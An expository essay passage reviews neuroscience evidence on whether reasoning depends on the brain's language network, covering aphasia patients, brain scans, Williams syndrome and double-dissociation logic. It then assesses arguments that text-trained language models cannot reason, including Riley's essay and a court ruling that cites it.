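The language network did respond more to Python than to nonwords, though, by 0.78, while the difference for ScratchJr was only 0.15 and not significant. English names inside the programs don't explain this, because the response was just as strong when Ivanova and colleagues replaced them with Japanese ones, even in people who knew no Japanese. They think the network was probably responding to some aspect of the underlying problems that was more prominent in the Python set. If so, the language network may have some part in solving certain problems,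 and they say more work is needed to find out what it is.

*Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (2020) reached a similar overall conclusion with 15 expert programmers. Code activated frontal and parietal areas distinct from the language network. These areas overlapped with those for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, mathematics. The study was done at Johns Hopkins University, so it adds evidence from outside Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT, which produced most of the other scanning evidence here.

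### Other people's beliefs

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, is harder to separate from language because people so often use it in conversation. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022) used stories and films instead of puzzles. They located the language and theory-of-mind networks in 43 people. Some of the material they played, including a story, a conversation and three silent films, was full of people's thoughts and motives, while another recording was a factual text about trees.

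If a brain area tracks something in a film, its signal should rise and fall at the same moments in everyone who watches. Paunov and colleagues therefore correlated each person's signal with the average signal of the others. During the text about trees, the correlation was about 0.20 in the language network and 0.09 in the theory-of-mind network. During the silent films, the correlation was about 0.10 higher in the theory-of-mind network than in the language network. The theory-of-mind network tracked thoughts and motives about equally well with and without words, while the language network tracked spoken material more closely than silent films.

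The separation was incomplete. The language network also followed the silent films to some extent, and followed speech about people more closely than the text about trees. Paunov and colleagues suggest that activity may spread between the two networks, which are known to interact. The text about trees may also have been less engaging, and it was the only one of its kind.

*Left-Hemisphere Cortical Language Regions Respond Equally to Observed Dialogue and Monologue* points in the same direction. Theory-of-mind areas responded more to dialogue than to monologue, but the left-hemisphere language areas did not, although the difference between the two networks was not statistically significant. By contrast, *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network*, a meta-analysis of 561 imaging studies, found a large overlap in the left hemisphere between areas active when people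 process sentence meaning and areas active during wordless theory-of-mind tasks. Because the meta-analysis pools locations from many group studies, it can't show whether the same tissue is active for both in any one person.

### Logic

The study in which S.A. and G.S. found hidden rules also included scans of 29 healthy adults. Seventeen of them did the hidden-rule task with lists of numbers and, as a control, applied a rule that the experimenters had just shown them. Seventeen did shape puzzles, in which they picked the odd one out of four patterns.

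Another group of 23 participants, some of whom also did the other tasks, judged syllogisms. A typical one began "If the block is large, then it is not yellow." In the easy version, participants learned that the block was large and judged whether it followed that the block was not yellow. In the hard version, they learned that the block was yellow and judged whether it followed that the block was not large. The table shows the differences that Kean and colleagues found in the language network.

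| Comparison | Difference in the language network | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences minus nonwords | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule minus applying one | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard minus easy syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard minus easy shape puzzles | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Finding a rule increased activity in the language network, but only about a sixth as much as reading sentences did. Even with this increase, the network responded no more strongly than it did to nonwords.

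The result for syllogisms is easier to misread because participants had to read the problems, so the network responded strongly to both versions, by about 1.9 compared with a resting baseline. The comparison shows that harder logic did not increase the network's response. But if the network contributed equally to the reasoning in both versions, subtracting one response from the other would hide that contribution. The shape puzzles are more informative because they contain no sentences. The network's response to the hard ones was close to zero even against the resting baseline, so there was little activity for a subtraction to hide.

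The multiple demand network responded strongly to finding rules and to the harder shape puzzles, but not to the harder syllogisms. A whole-brain search found that the harder syllogisms instead activated several other frontal and parietal areas, outside both the language and multiple demand networks. Coetzee and Monti had also found that areas sensitive to deduction differ from those sensitive to general difficulty. Reasoning is therefore not a single brain system that either includes or excludes language.

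### A wordless task that activates the language network

The study of pictured events is the clearest exception to the pattern so far. Participants saw line drawings of events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal or the reverse, and judged whether each event was plausible. In the control task, similar drawings drifted across the screen, and participants said whether they were moving left or right. They also did both tasks with written sentences describing such events.

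Judging plausibility activated the language network more than judging movement did, by 0.93 on average across sentences and pictures. The effect was stronger for sentences but clear for pictures too, and all six language regions responded more in the plausibility task. Difficulty can't explain much of the difference, because with pictures participants got 75% right on both tasks and took almost the same time. The language network of a healthy person is therefore active during at least one kind of thinking about pictures, and much more so than in the hidden-rule task.

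The second half of the study tested whether people need this activity. S.A. and P.R., who have extensive damage to the language network, judged the same pictures. In a separate session, they judged whether a sentence such as "the cop is arresting a criminal" matched the picture. Twelve healthy people of similar age did each task.

| | S.A. | P.R. | Healthy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pictured event plausible? | 91.0% | 84.6% | 95.7% |
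| Does the sentence match the picture? | 60.8% | 46.4% | 98.3% |

Both men could work out from pictures who was doing what to whom, and whether that was normal, even though they could not reliably match the same pictures to sentences. The task therefore does not require a working language network. But their scores don't show that losing it left their performance unaffected. The healthy participants' scores had a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so the Crawford-Howell test from the previous section gives t = −1.19 for S.A., which is unremarkable. For P.R. it gives t = −2.81 (p ≈ 0.02), which counts as a deficit. P.R. also scored well below S.A. on a standard matrix test, 36 out of 60 against 53, so damage outside the language network may have lowered his scores on both tasks.

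The study offers an explanation for why the language areas are active even though people don't need them for the task. Healthy participants may partly turn the pictures into words, which gives them a second source of information, because "cop" comes before "is arresting" more often in English than "criminal" does. Losing that source could explain the patients' slightly lower scores. But the study also argues that healthy people are unlikely to rely mainly on words here, because putting pictures into words is slow, happens after a person has grasped the meaning, and is rare unless the task asks for it or strains memory. These reasons also weaken the suggestion that participants were naming things at all.

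The case shows why neither kind of evidence is enough alone. A scan can reveal that an area is active during a task, but only damage or some other interference can show that the task depends on that area.

### Is the network too narrow, or the scanner too slow?

Some neuroscientists reject the idea of a separate language network. They argue that language is spread across the whole brain, and that what any one area does depends on its connections. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *What does it mean to understand language?* that there is evidence for this spread, since researchers can predict responses to the words of a story in areas across the cortex. They answer that areas outside the network also respond to pictures and other wordless material, and that they respond to language only after the language network has processed the words. Whether or not they are right about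 the order, activity elsewhere doesn't show that the language network reasons. A critic would need to find that the network itself responds to reasoning, as it did to the pictured events.

*The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences* (Murphy and Woolnough, 2024) replies to a review by Fedorenko and colleagues that called the network a "natural kind", a grouping that exists in the brain and not just in researchers' definitions. Murphy and Woolnough agree with the review that the rear of the temporal lobe may be the network's most critical part. Diversity within the network would matter for reasoning if an average over the whole network hid one part that reasons, but Kean and colleagues checked five language areas separately and got similar results in each.

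A more serious difficulty is that the fMRI signal changes slowly, over seconds, so it could miss a language area's brief contribution to one step of an argument. Kean and colleagues accept this and suggest looking for such contributions with electrodes inside the brain, which record activity much faster.

### Distracting people with words

Researchers can also test whether people use language for a task by having them do something else that requires language at the same time. If people then do worse at the task, they may have been relying on words. Baldo and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse.

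Kean and colleagues argue that many studies of verbal distraction fall short of what a convincing experiment would need:

- The experimenter compares the verbal distraction with a wordless one, and first checks that the two are equally hard when people do them alone.
- The verbal distraction harms the reasoning task reliably more than the wordless one does.
- The wordless distraction harms some other task. Otherwise it may simply be too weak to disturb anything.

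They know of no study with unambiguous evidence that people think in words or grammar. This is a criticism of the existing experiments, and a better experiment could still find an effect.

The answer may also differ between people. *Role of Two Types of Syntactic Embedding in Belief Attribution in Adults* used a distraction experiment to test whether adults need grammar to work out what others believe. The results suggested that most adults do not, though language may help children acquire the ability. The results for adults with Asperger syndrome indirectly supported the opposite view, perhaps because these adults use language to make up for difficulty in understanding other minds. Two people could therefore give the same answer to a question about beliefs even if only one of them used language to reach it.

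### The voice in the head

Many people say they think in words, and some talk themselves through hard problems. This is evidence that words come to mind during reasoning, but it does not show what the words do. Someone who mutters "carry the two" while adding numbers may be using the phrase to calculate, or to remember a result that other parts of the brain produced.

The scans fit the second possibility better. Harder sums did not increase activity in the language tissue of Broca's area, even though mental arithmetic would seem to require some silent speech. Remembering more digits did increase activity in one part of that tissue, as one would expect if people were rehearsing the digits.

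Kean and colleagues allow that language can support reasoning in this way. Words can store the intermediate products of a line of reasoning, as numerals or a Venn diagram can, though nobody yet knows whether words do it better. This is weaker than claiming that people reason in sentences, but the storage may matter a great deal in practice, because a long argument can easily exceed what a person can keep in mind.

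### What the language network does

The network recognises words and works out how they fit together. Shain, Kean and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed sensitivity to syntax and semantics throughout the language network*, found that the whole network is sensitive to both grammar and meaning, though the degree varies between its parts. Many researchers had expected separate areas for the two. According to EvLab's *The internal architecture of language*, a summary by Fedorenko's laboratory, the sensitivity to both appears throughout the network in carefully controlled experiments and when people listen to ordinary speech.

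The language network's output seems to be fairly abstract. Casto and colleagues report that the network responds in similar ways to a sentence and its paraphrase, and to the same content in different languages. It also responds a little to pictures and silent videos, which they explain by saying that language and vision both reflect the structure of the world. This offers another way to interpret the results with pictured events, since a picture of an arrest could activate the network without the viewer putting it into words.

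Casto and colleagues nevertheless call the network's understanding shallow. They argue that it captures how people use words without connecting the words to what a person knows about the world. Their main evidence is that the network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to an ordinary sentence about walking a dog in the park. But two sentences can produce equally strong responses with different patterns of activity, and those patterns might differ between sense and nonsense. The patients are better evidence that knowledge of the world is stored elsewhere, since S.A. could tell a likely arrest from an unlikely one even though most of his language network was destroyed.

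Casto and colleagues propose that deep understanding requires the language network to pass information to other parts of the brain. A reader who learns that a man is moving wet glue from one piece of wood to another may picture him scraping it off with a knife or pressing the two pieces together, since the sentence fits both. Systems for reasoning about physical objects would supply the details, just as other systems would supply a character's motives or the layout of a room. These systems also process what people see, so Casto and colleagues don't count them as part of the language network.

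The idea is still a hypothesis. Earlier experiments seemed to show that reading about movements or sensations activates the brain areas for moving and sensing, but some of those results depended on the task and others failed to replicate. Casto and colleagues therefore propose locating each receiving system in each participant, as researchers already do for language, and then checking when reading activates it. They expect that reading will sometimes not activate these systems. The language network's shallow understanding may be enough to exchange pleasantries with a receptionist or half-listen to a spouse complain about their day.

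## Can people speak fluently while reasoning poorly, and what would that prove?

S.A. and G.S. could reason after losing their grammar, and brain scans suggest that healthy people also do much of their reasoning outside the language network. Neither finding shows that a person can speak well without reasoning well. Fluent speech could still depend on reasoning, just as writing down a new tune depends on thinking one up, even though a composer can think up a tune without writing it down.

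Mahowald and colleagues base their distinction between formal and functional competence on brain scans and on people with aphasia, and the patients they describe had lost language but could still think. Doubting a fluent machine's reasoning by analogy with people requires the opposite case, someone who speaks grammatically and coherently but reasons badly. There are several candidates, but all have problems.

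### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome is a genetic condition that affects about one in 7,500 newborns and results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People with it have an average IQ of about 60, with individual scores from 20 to 106, and they have severe trouble with spatial tasks. Many are talkative. *Williams syndrome*, a paper on the control of speech movements, cites a study of 43 schoolchildren with the condition, 84% of whom had fluent, articulate speech.

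*Early Communicative Development in Williams Syndrome* traces scientific interest in the syndrome to 1985, when a 14-year-old girl known as Crystal came to Ursula Bellugi's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. Bellugi's team studied her and two other teenagers with the syndrome. All three reasoned at a level that most children outgrow at about seven, yet the team judged their language to be "intact". A later comparison with teenagers who had Down syndrome and similar IQs seemed to confirm this. But people with Down syndrome often have particular trouble with grammar, so the comparison favored the Williams group.

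Later work undermined most of the claim that language is intact in Williams syndrome. Brock (2007), in *Language abilities in Williams syndrome*, reviewed the evidence and found little sign that grammar, speech sounds or conversational skill were better than nonverbal ability would predict. Only the understanding of single words was relatively good. Dąbrowska (2015), in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, describes a study in which children with Williams syndrome did as well on language tests as children with specific language impairment, who have poor language despite a normal nonverbal IQ. Calling the first group's language intact would therefore mean calling the second group's intact too, despite their diagnosis.

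Even the strong vocabulary seen in Williams syndrome is hard to interpret. In *Impaired Spatial Category Representations in Williams Syndrome*, the Williams group knew more words than typical seven-year-olds but solved pattern puzzles at the level of five- and six-year-olds. The puzzles are visual, so the low scores may partly reflect poor spatial ability. An older person has also had more years to learn words than a child with the same puzzle score. *Do children with Williams syndrome really have good vocabulary knowledge?* (Brock, Jarrold and colleagues, 2007) uses data from 41 children to illustrate the many such difficulties in comparing vocabulary with nonverbal reasoning.

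The debate continues. In *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability*, Achimova, Musolino and colleagues (2026) tested 32 adults with the syndrome on words such as "some", "all" and "or". Participants heard a prediction, for example that all of the clouds would turn grey, then watched an animation and said whether the prediction was right. Their scores were close to perfect. In a second experiment, they chose which of two such words better described a picture, and got more than 90% right. Achimova and colleagues conclude that complex linguistic knowledge can develop despite intellectual disability, although they also cite a meta-analysis of 38 studies that found weaker grammar than in typical people of the same age or mental age.

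However, these experiments are imperfect evidence for language without reasoning. Achimova and colleagues argue that people learn what "all" means by grasping relations between sets, and that they know, for instance, that whatever is true of all the clouds is true of some of them. That inference is a simple piece of logic, so the adults who passed had kept some reasoning as well as the words for it.

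An older finding is closer to the worry about chatbots. Teenagers and adults with Williams syndrome could name animals and recite facts about them roughly as well as typical ten-year-olds. But their understanding of life and death was at a preschool level, and they had no category of living things that included both animals and plants. Their speech was more advanced than their understanding, but this is a difference of degree, far from intact language with no reasoning behind it.

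### Christopher, dementia and confabulation

Christopher, whom the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied for years, could read and communicate in more than fifteen languages but could not live independently. He scored around average or better on verbal tests in English and far below average on nonverbal ones. He is a better example of fluent language with poor reasoning than most people with Williams syndrome, because his English was good by ordinary standards, not just for someone with his IQ. But he is one man with a very unusual talent. Verbal intelligence tests also include questions that take some reasoning, and some nonverbal tests are harder for people who have trouble with vision or coordination, as he did.

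Some people with dementia keep their grammar while losing much else. In 1979, Schwartz, Marin and Saffran described a woman, W.L.P., who no longer knew what many common words meant but could still largely work out from a sentence's grammar who had done what to whom. S.A. had nearly the opposite pattern, understanding most single words but failing on this kind of sentence. W.L.P.'s case shows that grammar can survive a severe loss of knowledge. However, word meanings are part of formal linguistic competence, so her language was also impaired, and someone talking to her would soon have noticed.

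People who confabulate usually have intact language. After certain kinds of brain damage that affect memory, a patient who has been in hospital for weeks may describe in detail what he did at the office yesterday, without intending to deceive. Commentators often compare this to the facts that chatbots invent. The comparison is fair when it comes to truth, since a listener can't tell from the patient's sentences that the story is false. But some of these patients do well on intelligence tests. Their main trouble is with remembering and with checking what they seem to remember, so confabulation is a poor example of fluency without reasoning.

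Neurologists classify Wernicke's aphasia as a "fluent" aphasia because the words come easily, at a normal speed and with normal intonation. But many of the words are wrong or don't exist, and the speaker understands little of what other people say. In the argument about machines, fluency means producing coherent text, and a transcript of this speech would not be coherent. The patients with Wernicke's aphasia who could not get past the first category of the card-sorting test had lost language and also did badly at reasoning, so they don't show a dissociation between the two.

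### When one task is simply harder

A single dissociation proves little. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a man with a damaged knee who can walk but can't run. His injury doesn't show that walking and running depend on different joints, because running simply demands more of the same knee.

Brain damage could leave a person speaking fluently but reasoning poorly even if one system served both abilities. Adults have practised everyday grammar for decades and use it without effort, while puzzles are designed to be hard. The damaged system could therefore have enough capacity left for conversation but too little for puzzles.

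In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a remedy he called double dissociation. One patient does normally on task 1 and badly on task 2, and a second patient, with damage elsewhere in the brain, does the reverse. Someone who could run but not walk would show that running isn't merely harder on the knee. S.A. provides this kind of evidence for language and reasoning. He excelled at matrix puzzles but failed on reversible sentences, which healthy people find trivial. It is hard to see how one general system could lose the easy task and keep the difficult one.

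Two patients with opposite patterns are not always enough to show that two abilities are separate, though. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* discusses how such patterns can be resource artefacts, which arise when two tasks depend on the same mental resource in different ways. Performance on task 1 might stay high until half the resource is gone and then collapse, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. A patient with mild damage might then score 90% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, and a patient with severe damage 10% and 30%. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does the reverse, but both have damage to the same resource. A sign of this artefact is that the mildly damaged patient outscores the other on both tasks. The evidence is more convincing when each patient outscores the other on one task, as S.A. would presumably outscore W.L.P. on puzzles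 and W.L.P. would outscore S.A. on grammar.

Teuber thought that "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation. Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* that a double dissociation never amounts to proof, and that neuropsychologists don't need proof. They infer separate systems because that best explains the patients they have seen, and, as with any scientific theory, a better explanation may turn up. Their inference also assumes that damage removes parts of an ordinary mind without adding new ones. That assumption is reasonable for an adult who has a stroke, but much less safe for Christopher and for people with Williams syndrome, whose brains were already unusual when they learned to speak.

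### A double dissociation without separate modules

In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut showed that a double dissociation can arise in a system with no separate part for each task. He used a small word-reading neural network that he and Tim Shallice had built to imitate deep dyslexia, a reading disorder. People with this disorder may read "forest" as "tree", and usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. One patient, P.W., correctly read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words. Plaut and Shallice knew of one exception, C.A.V., who correctly read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. By the usual logic, these opposite patterns are evidence that the brain has separate systems for the two kinds of word.

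The network learned twenty pairs of words that differ by one letter, such as "tent" and "rent". It reads a word in three stages:

1. Units that represent the letters send signals through ten intermediate units to 98 meaning units. Each meaning unit stands for a feature, such as "soft", "found on farms" or "has duration". This is the direct pathway.
2. The meaning units exchange signals with ten "clean-up" units. Over several rounds, this loop pulls a rough pattern of features towards the nearest meaning that the network has learned.
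3. A second set of connections turns the finished pattern into the sounds of the word.

Plaut and Shallice gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 features and the abstract words only 4.7, because people find it easier to list facts about a tent than about rent. After training, the network read all forty words correctly. The researchers then removed connections at random, fifty times for each location and amount of damage, and counted the words the network could still read.

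| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 20% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The reversal occurs because concrete words have more features than abstract ones. A concrete word switches on many meaning units, which together drive the clean-up units strongly. An abstract word switches on so few that most clean-up units stay near the middle of their range and contribute little. During training, the network therefore learns to rely on the clean-up loop mainly for concrete words. When damage to the direct pathway garbles the first rough pattern, the loop can often repair "tent" but not "rent". When most of the loop is gone, the network loses the clean-up it relied on for "tent", but the direct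 pathway can still produce the few features of "rent". Mild damage to the loop affects both kinds of word about equally.

Concrete and abstract words both pass through both pathways of this network, so no part of it is reserved for either kind. In the 1995 paper, Plaut also examined damaged networks individually, as though each were a patient. According to Malharin and colleagues, damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, depending on which connections happened to be lost.

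Bullinaria thinks the dispute is partly about the word "module". The two pathways do different jobs, so it isn't surprising that damage to them has different effects. He also warns that in a very small network, a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module. In his simulations, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks grew, and avoiding the problem could take tens or hundreds of times as many units as the task required. Plaut's network had ten intermediate units and ten clean-up units, so some of the variation between his "patients" may have come from its small size.

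Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units, only connections from letters to meanings and among the meanings. They made a hundred damaged copies at each level of damage. Cutting connections from letters to meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level some copies showed the opposite pattern. Cutting connections among the meanings almost always harmed concrete words more, so only half of Plaut's result reappeared. The measure may have contributed to this, because they scored each word by the distance between the correct features and those the network produced, and a word with eighteen features can lose more of them than a word with five.

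Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that the opposite cases in their single-mechanism network are just the two ends of a bell curve. If neuropsychologists examine many patients and publish the most striking cases, they may be selecting both ends in the same way.

The patients' scores alone can't rule out the possibility that language and reasoning, like concrete and abstract words, use the same machinery but rely on different parts of it. The brain scans make this less likely, because language and most reasoning tasks activated different areas. Davies points out more generally that knowing where damage or activity is can help decide between explanations that fit patients' scores equally well.

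A single fluent person who reasons badly is enough to show that fluency doesn't guarantee good reasoning, even if both abilities depend on one system and reasoning is simply the harder task. How strongly fluency suggests good reasoning depends on how often the two occur together.

### Why vocabulary and reasoning go together in healthy people

Damage can impair one ability and spare another, even when people who are better at one tend to be better at the other. A person can lose the use of an arm without any harm to the legs, yet people with strong arms tend to have strong legs because exercise, nutrition and health affect both.

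In the large samples used to set norms for the Wechsler adult intelligence tests, vocabulary scores have a correlation of roughly 0.5 with scores on matrix puzzles, which test reasoning. If the scores follow bell curves, then when two people are picked at random, the one with the larger vocabulary is also better at the puzzles about two times in three. Someone whose vocabulary is in the top sixth has about an 80% chance of being above average at the puzzles, so a large vocabulary is useful but fallible evidence of how well a stranger reasons.

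Vocabulary is only a stand-in for fluency. Nearly every adult speaks coherently, so ordinary fluency can't distinguish good reasoners from poor ones. People notice rarer signs, such as a precise choice of words or a clear account of a difficult subject. But grammar varies more than one might expect. Dąbrowska describes an experiment in which native English speakers heard a sentence and chose between two pictures. Postgraduate students made almost no errors. People in manual and clerical jobs who had left school early got 88% right on passives such as "The girl was hugged by the boy", but 43% on sentences such as "Every mug has a toothbrush in it", where guessing would give 50%.

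Some of those who did badly then had a short lesson on one type of sentence, and they were almost perfect on it both afterwards and twelve weeks later. They had evidently lacked experience with the construction, not the ability to learn it. Schooling also gives practice with abstract problems, so it can raise both language and reasoning scores without either ability depending on the other. Reasoning can help language too, since people who reason well will guess the meanings of more new words from context.

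This is why we can judge people's reasoning passably well from their fluency. Mahowald and colleagues think we learn to judge speakers through a lifetime of conversation with other humans. Those habits are reasonable among people because the same childhood, schooling and health shape both how a person talks and how well they think. A language model has none of these, so we can't use the correlation of 0.5 to infer how its prose relates to its reasoning.

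## Does the human evidence show that a model trained on text cannot reason?

The inference from dissociation also applies a finding about people to machines. It goes from evidence that adults use mostly separate brain areas for language and reasoning to the claim that a network trained on text cannot reason. The evidence supports that claim only with a further premise that links human brains to such networks.

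### Riley's argument

The best-known attempt to connect them is *Large language mistake*, an essay by Benjamin Riley that the technology site The Verge published in November 2025. Riley, the founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, was answering the heads of Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, who had predicted that AI would soon match or surpass human experts. In outline, he argued:

1. Human thinking is largely independent of human language.
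2. Chatbots run on language models, which find correlations among pieces of text and predict what comes next. They are therefore models of language.
3. So they imitate how people communicate, not how people think and reason.
4. More text and more computing power will improve the model of language but won't turn it into something that thinks.
5. So we have little reason to expect that scaling up language models will produce intelligence equal to ours.

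Riley supported the first step with evidence from brain scans, people with aphasia, and babies, who explore and learn before they can talk. The third step turns a finding about people into a claim about machines, which requires the unstated assumption that a network trained on language acquires only what the human language system provides.

The conclusion in step 5 is more cautious than step 3. Riley conceded that machines might reach general intelligence by their own method, as chess programs beat people without playing as they do, but he saw no obvious reason to expect this from training on text. In a later post, which the blogger rollofthedice2 quotes in *The Larger Language Mistake*, he claimed only that "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient to deliver omniscient robots".

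The stronger version spread further. Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* covered the essay for the news site Futurism, and Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* drew 289 comments. According to rollofthedice2, Riley was delighted by praise from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik.

### A citation in court

Days after the essay appeared, Judge F. Kay Behm, a federal judge in Michigan, quoted it in *Jarrus v. Governor* and fined Michael Jarrus and his mother $300 each over three citations that ChatGPT had generated. The cases were real, but the brief misstated what they had decided. It also still contained the phrase "Here's the revised Paragraph 2". The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025) reproduces long extracts from the ruling.

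Behm wrote that "an LLM [large language model] does not reason in the way a litigant must." The ruling then quotes Riley as saying that such models "emulate the communicative function of language" and not the separate process of thinking. A screenshot in The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition* (2025) shows that the ruling credits Riley by name. Behm reasoned that a model that overstates what a case decided has pieced together a plausible sentence that may or may not be true, rather than made a mistake in logic.

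The fines didn't depend on this theory. Rule 11 of the federal court rules makes people responsible for the legal claims they file, and the brief was wrong whether the software had reasoned badly or not at all. One misdescribed case also can't show how the error arose, since a lawyer who misremembers a case writes a plausible sentence too. Behm made the more useful point that a judge who recognises the name of a real case may assume that the brief describes it accurately. That assumption is close to the inference from fluency, and Behm's warning holds whatever goes on inside the model.

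### What the neuroscientists claimed

Riley's main scientific source was *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, which Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson published in Nature in 2024. The paper uses the evidence from the patients and brain scans to argue that language is not the basis of thought. It also argues that languages have the features expected of a good code for sharing thoughts. They are concise, easy to produce, learn and understand, and can be understood despite noise. For example, speakers tend to keep related words close together, which reduces the load on the listener's memory, and languages can have ambiguous words because context usually makes the meaning clear.

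Riley's first step is roughly right as a summary of the adult evidence, although some people with aphasia reason badly and the language network responds to some wordless tasks. His appeal to babies is less secure for deduction. Kean and colleagues note that babies seem to generalise from examples very early, but that researchers disagree about deduction. Some think that infants who can't yet speak can work out that a toy hidden under one of two cups is under the second if they see that the first is empty. Others have found that children as old as two and a half fail simple problems of this kind. Those failures could mean that deduction requires some language, or that the tasks demand more attention and self-control than small children have.

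Even if the first step were true without exception, it would tell us which brain tissue people use, not what a learner can pick up from text. The Nature paper concludes that language "only reflects, rather than gives rise to, the signature sophistication of human cognition". Rollofthedice2 focuses on the word "reflects". A reflection has to resemble what it reflects, so language that reflects thinking must carry information about it, even if the two depend on separate systems in the brain.

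In chess, for example, the part of a player's brain that writes "Nf3" on the score sheet may not be the part that chose to move the knight. A player could lose the ability to write moves down and still play well. Yet score sheets contain a great deal of information about how good players choose their moves, and a person who studied enough of them could learn to play.

The claim that language is for communication therefore does little to help Riley's argument. The better language encodes thoughts, the more a network could learn about thinking from it.

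### What is a language model a model of?

Riley's second step depends partly on the name "language model". In the technical sense, a language model is anything that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. This definition applies to any sequence of symbols. Developers train these models on computer programs, tables, proofs and records of chess games as well as ordinary prose, and a model has to predict all of it.

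The design of the network isn't specific to language either. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, can also classify images. Before training, no part of the network corresponds to the brain's language network or any other brain system. Training determines what each part does, and researchers can find that out only by examining the trained network.

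Riley also argued that people who lose language can still think, fall in love and move about the world, but that nothing is left of a language model if you take its language away. Many readers found this comparison persuasive. Rollofthedice2 replies that nothing is left of a brain's abilities either if you take away its neural activity. The comparison is also flawed because it removes different things in the two cases. S.A. lost language at 45, after he had learned to reason. A model without any language has had no training, so it resembles a newborn more than it resembles S.A. A fair comparison would damage the parts of a trained model that handle grammar, then test whether it could still do arithmetic.

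### How predicting text can reward reasoning

Text records the results of much human reasoning, and sometimes the steps. The last line of a proof follows from the lines above it, and the solution to a detective story follows from the clues. To predict such text well, a network has to follow the argument or do something else that works equally well.

The measure of error shows why. A model's average error on a body of text has two parts:

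average error = H + D

Here *H* is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. *D* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only if they match everywhere. If some continuations depend on reasoning, a model that neither reasons nor finds a substitute for it will have a *D* above zero, leaving an error for training to correct.

Turing's paper includes the sum 34957 plus 70764, for which the correct answer is 105721. A model that could predict only that a six-digit number came next would give each possibility a probability of one in 900,000, and its error would be 19.8 bits (using logarithms to base 2). A model that could add, and gave the right answer a probability of 95%, would have an error of 0.07 bits. Training therefore strongly rewards correct addition wherever a sum appears.

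But such sums may be rare. If one appeared in every million tokens, learning to add would lower the average error by only 0.00002 bits per token. A small network might gain more from predicting common phrases better. It could also memorise frequent sums instead of learning to add. And people usually publish their conclusions without the rough work, so a network often has to predict a result without seeing the steps that led to it.

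Training favours whatever reduces a model's prediction error, which may be a shortcut. Lupyan and colleagues make the optimistic case with a joke from social media that ChatGPT does "whatever it takes" to predict the next token, which overstates what training guarantees. The mathematics shows that training a model to predict text can favour reasoning, so the assumption behind Riley's third step isn't true by definition, but this doesn't show that any particular model has learned to reason.

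### Does language help to build thought?

Lupyan and colleagues also think that language does more for human thought than the brain scans suggest. In their view, a vocabulary stores abstractions that earlier generations worked out, and learning these is much easier for a child than reinventing them.

Number words are their clearest example. Very few people could invent a counting system, but nearly every child who hears one learns it. They cite a 2011 study by Spaepen and colleagues of deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up without a sign language and communicated through gestures of their own. Although these adults lived among people who counted and used money, they could not reliably match the number of objects in one set to the number in another when the sets had more than three objects.

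Deaf people who grow up without a conventional sign language also tend to have trouble with some kinds of spatial reasoning and with working out what other people believe. But adults who lose language through a stroke usually don't have much trouble working out others' beliefs. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language is important while people are first learning about other minds, since people find out what others think mainly by being told. Adults who have already learned about other minds can manage without language.

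The evidence from language deprivation has the same weakness as the case of Chelsea, the deaf woman who was first exposed to language as an adult. People who grow up without language also miss years of conversation and usually much of their schooling. So we can't tell whether any difficulty they have in thinking comes from lacking words or from lacking the information other people get through words.

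Experiments on adults avoid this problem, because the researcher controls what people see. Zettersten and Lupyan found that people learn a new category more easily when its parts are easy to name. For example, people do better at sorting patches of colour into two groups when the colours have familiar names. This suggests that names help people notice and remember the features that matter. It doesn't show that people sort the colours by reasoning in sentences.

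### Learning through language and thinking in it

Kean and colleagues limit their conclusion to "mature brains" and say that their study does not address whether language helps children acquire logical concepts or learn to reason. They also point out that expressing an idea in a diagram does not show that a person thinks in diagrams, and they think the same applies to sentences. Language could therefore help people learn to reason even if they do not reason in language.

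In Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026), Fedorenko agrees that culture has strong effects but adds that many scientists confuse them with the effects of language. On this view, counting is a cultural invention, and number words are one way of passing it on. S.O.'s case fits this account well. After his stroke, he could still write numerals but seldom the matching words. Number words may have helped him learn about numbers as a child, but he no longer needed them to use what he had learned.

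Lupyan and colleagues accept that people need not think in words. They object to the broader claim that thought is independent of language, because a skill can be learned through language and later rely on different mechanisms. Similarly, they argue that a language model may use different mechanisms for making verbs agree with their subjects and for diagnosing patients, but this doesn't show that it could have learned to diagnose patients without language.

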